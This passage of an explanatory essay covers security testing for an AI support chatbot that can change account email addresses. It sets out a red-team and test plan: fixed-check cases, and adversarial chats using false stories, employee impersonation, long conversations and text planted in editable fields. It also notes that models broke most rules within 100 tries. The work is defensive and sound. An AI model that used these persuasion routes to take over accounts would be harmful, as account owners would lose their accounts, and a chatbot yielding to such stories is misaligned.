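The trials also have to differ from each other. If testers write 30 false stories and try each one 100 times, they test those 30 stories thoroughly. But for estimating the failure rate on new stories, the sample is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 10%.

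### Why the calculation fails against attackers

The calculation assumes that the test chats are a random sample of the chats the chatbot will have. An operator can come close to this for honest customers by sampling last month's requests. But attackers look for a request that works and then keep using it, so their requests aren't random.

If one wording in a million gets past the chatbot, a test of 3,000 random wordings would miss it 99.7% of the time. If honest customers also used random wordings, 100,000 chats a day would produce about one accident every ten days, which the platform might consider tolerable. But a thief who found that wording would succeed on every attempt and could post it on Telegram. The failure rate therefore depends on who uses the chatbot as well as on the chatbot itself.

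Having testers play the attacker helps, but 3,000 adversarial chats without a successful attack put an upper bound on the success rate only for attackers who resemble those testers. Bozdemir's *DEF CON 33*, an account of the 2025 hacker conference written for HackerOne, describes a talk by Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee on this problem. They listed the choices behind a red-teaming exercise, including who the testers are, how long they have, which version they attack and what counts as success. Two exercises that are both called red teaming can therefore produce completely different results. Readers can learn very little from a platform's announcement that its chatbot "passed red teaming" unless the platform also publishes those choices.

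Another speaker, Jason Ross of Salesforce, thought many current testing teams underperformed, partly because they relied on single-shot attacks. Real attackers can keep trying for days, and in laboratory tests most models broke nearly all of their rules within 100 tries.

It may be better to report security test results in terms of the testers' effort than as a percentage. A result such as "ten experienced testers, paid for each success, found nothing in two weeks" is harder to chart than a failure rate below 0.1%, but it gives a better idea of how much effort an attack would take, although another tester might still succeed within hours.

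A fixed check avoids this problem, because it ignores the wording and leaves testers only a short list of cases to try.

### A minimum test plan for an email change

The following plan is a sketch for Ruth's request. It assumes that the platform requires proof of ownership naming both the account and the new address, and that testers use invented accounts on a copy of the live system.

In the first part, a test program bypasses the language model and sends commands directly to the account service, then looks up which address is on the account.

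| Command | Correct result |
|---|---|
| New address, no proof of ownership | Refuse |
| Proof that belongs to another account | Refuse |
| Proof that names a different new address | Refuse |
| Expired or already used proof | Refuse |
| Correct code from the new mailbox, but no other proof | Refuse |
| Password reset to an address added minutes earlier | Refuse until the waiting period ends |
| Any change while the verification system is down | Refuse |
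| Two changes at once with the same proof | Accept one at most |
| Valid proof for this account and this address | Accept, and warn every address on file |

Two of these cases, the code from the new mailbox and the reset to a newly added address, come from the Instagram attack as Global News and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Helpdesk Hijack* (2026) describe it. Testing each step alone might miss the danger of the sequence, because a reset link sent to the address on file looks proper. The last case is meant to detect a service that refuses everyone.

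The program should run all nine cases through every route to the account service, such as the website, the phone app, the help form, the chatbot and the screen that staff use. Five routes make 45 tests, which take minutes to run. All 45 results must be correct to pass.

By Meta's account of the flaw, its recovery tool would have failed a similar test immediately. But someone would first have had to include the tool in the list of routes to test, and compiling a complete list is the hardest part. Engineers shouldn't rely on memory to do this, and can instead search the code for every program with permission to change an address or send a reset link.

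Testers can draw further test cases from NIST's rules, such as trying to guess a code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who gets five guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding it. Without a limit on guesses, a program would eventually find the code. A tester can check in a minute whether guesses are limited.

The second part of the test is run with the model back in place. People who did not build the chatbot, along with automated attackers, try to persuade it to change an address. They should work in several languages and try plain requests like the one at Instagram, false stories, claims to be an employee, long conversations that return to the same point, and text planted in fields that customers can edit.

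Testers record whether the model sent a forbidden command and, separately, whether the account changed. If the account changed in any test, the fixed check is broken and the launch should wait. Forbidden commands have no natural pass mark, but the platform can choose a limit beforehand, perhaps 1% of chats, and investigate anything above it. Testers also need to read the replies in case the chatbot gives a stranger the account owner's phone number.

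Some of the simulated customers must be honest. A few hundred should hold a valid proof, and others should have lost everything, as Ruth has. The platform then learns how many people the chatbot turns away by mistake, and whether it sends people like Ruth to a route that might help them.

It makes sense to use both human and automated attackers. Bozdemir describes an experiment on a university network in which AI agents found their first way in after 18 minutes and human testers after 45, but the agents missed flaws that people noticed instantly. The agents dated from 2025, and newer ones probably miss fewer such flaws.

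The third part is repeating the tests. The 45 fixed-check tests should run automatically before every change to the account service, the chatbot's tools or the verification system, and a single wrong result should block the change. The adversarial chats should run again whenever the model or its instructions change. Some should stay the same so that results are comparable, and some should be new because developers tend to fix only the attacks they have seen.

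Small samples make this comparison unreliable. If the old version sent a forbidden command in 10 of 500 chats and the new one does so in 20 of 500, the rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but the difference could still be chance. With 2,000 chats for each version, the same doubling would be very unlikely to be chance.

The platform can also run a small test continuously on the live service. Every hour, a program asks the chatbot to move an invented account to an address that isn't on file. The platform would still need to review its logs, but the hourly request helps because live systems change after launch and no longer match the copy that testers saw. At Instagram, this test might have raised an alarm within an hour of the fault appearing, if the request had taken the faulty route.

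### Do testers need new methods?

One view is that the existing methods suffice and companies neglect to use them. Someone who tested web forms twenty years ago would recognize everything in the first part of the plan. NIST's decision to build its agent overlays from existing controls also supports this view. So does a report by the security company Zscaler on red-teaming exercises at companies, in which full adversarial scans of AI systems revealed critical vulnerabilities "within minutes," according to CIO Dive. Zscaler sells protection for such systems, but if the finding is even roughly right, those companies had not run scans that were already available.

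Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's Top 10 for language models, similarly wants security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can do. Conventional tests work well on such controls.

The opposing view is that language models fail in ways conventional tests weren't designed to find. OWASP makes this argument for its testing guide, because AI systems don't behave the same way every time. Chris Sheehan, an executive at Applause, says companies lack expertise in red teaming and that existing evaluation tools often give "low-resolution, low-fidelity data" that is too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. Both have something to promote, but gaps in the official documents support their view. NIST is still settling the vocabulary, and no standard specifies how strong an attacker a support chatbot must withstand.

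For changing an email address, the first view is more convincing. The most damaging known failure was of a kind that ordinary tests catch, and the surveys suggest that most companies don't even do the adversarial testing already available. A platform whose code controls who may change an address can test that code without waiting for a new standard.

The second view is right when the model itself makes a judgment, such as whether Ruth's story deserves a closer look or how much to tell a stranger about an account. There is no agreed way to test those judgments or to compare two platforms that make them. A common test would need a shared set of false stories, equally odd but true stories from honest customers, and rules for reporting how hard the attackers tried. Somebody would also have to keep replacing the stories, since developers would soon train their chatbots on any that became public.
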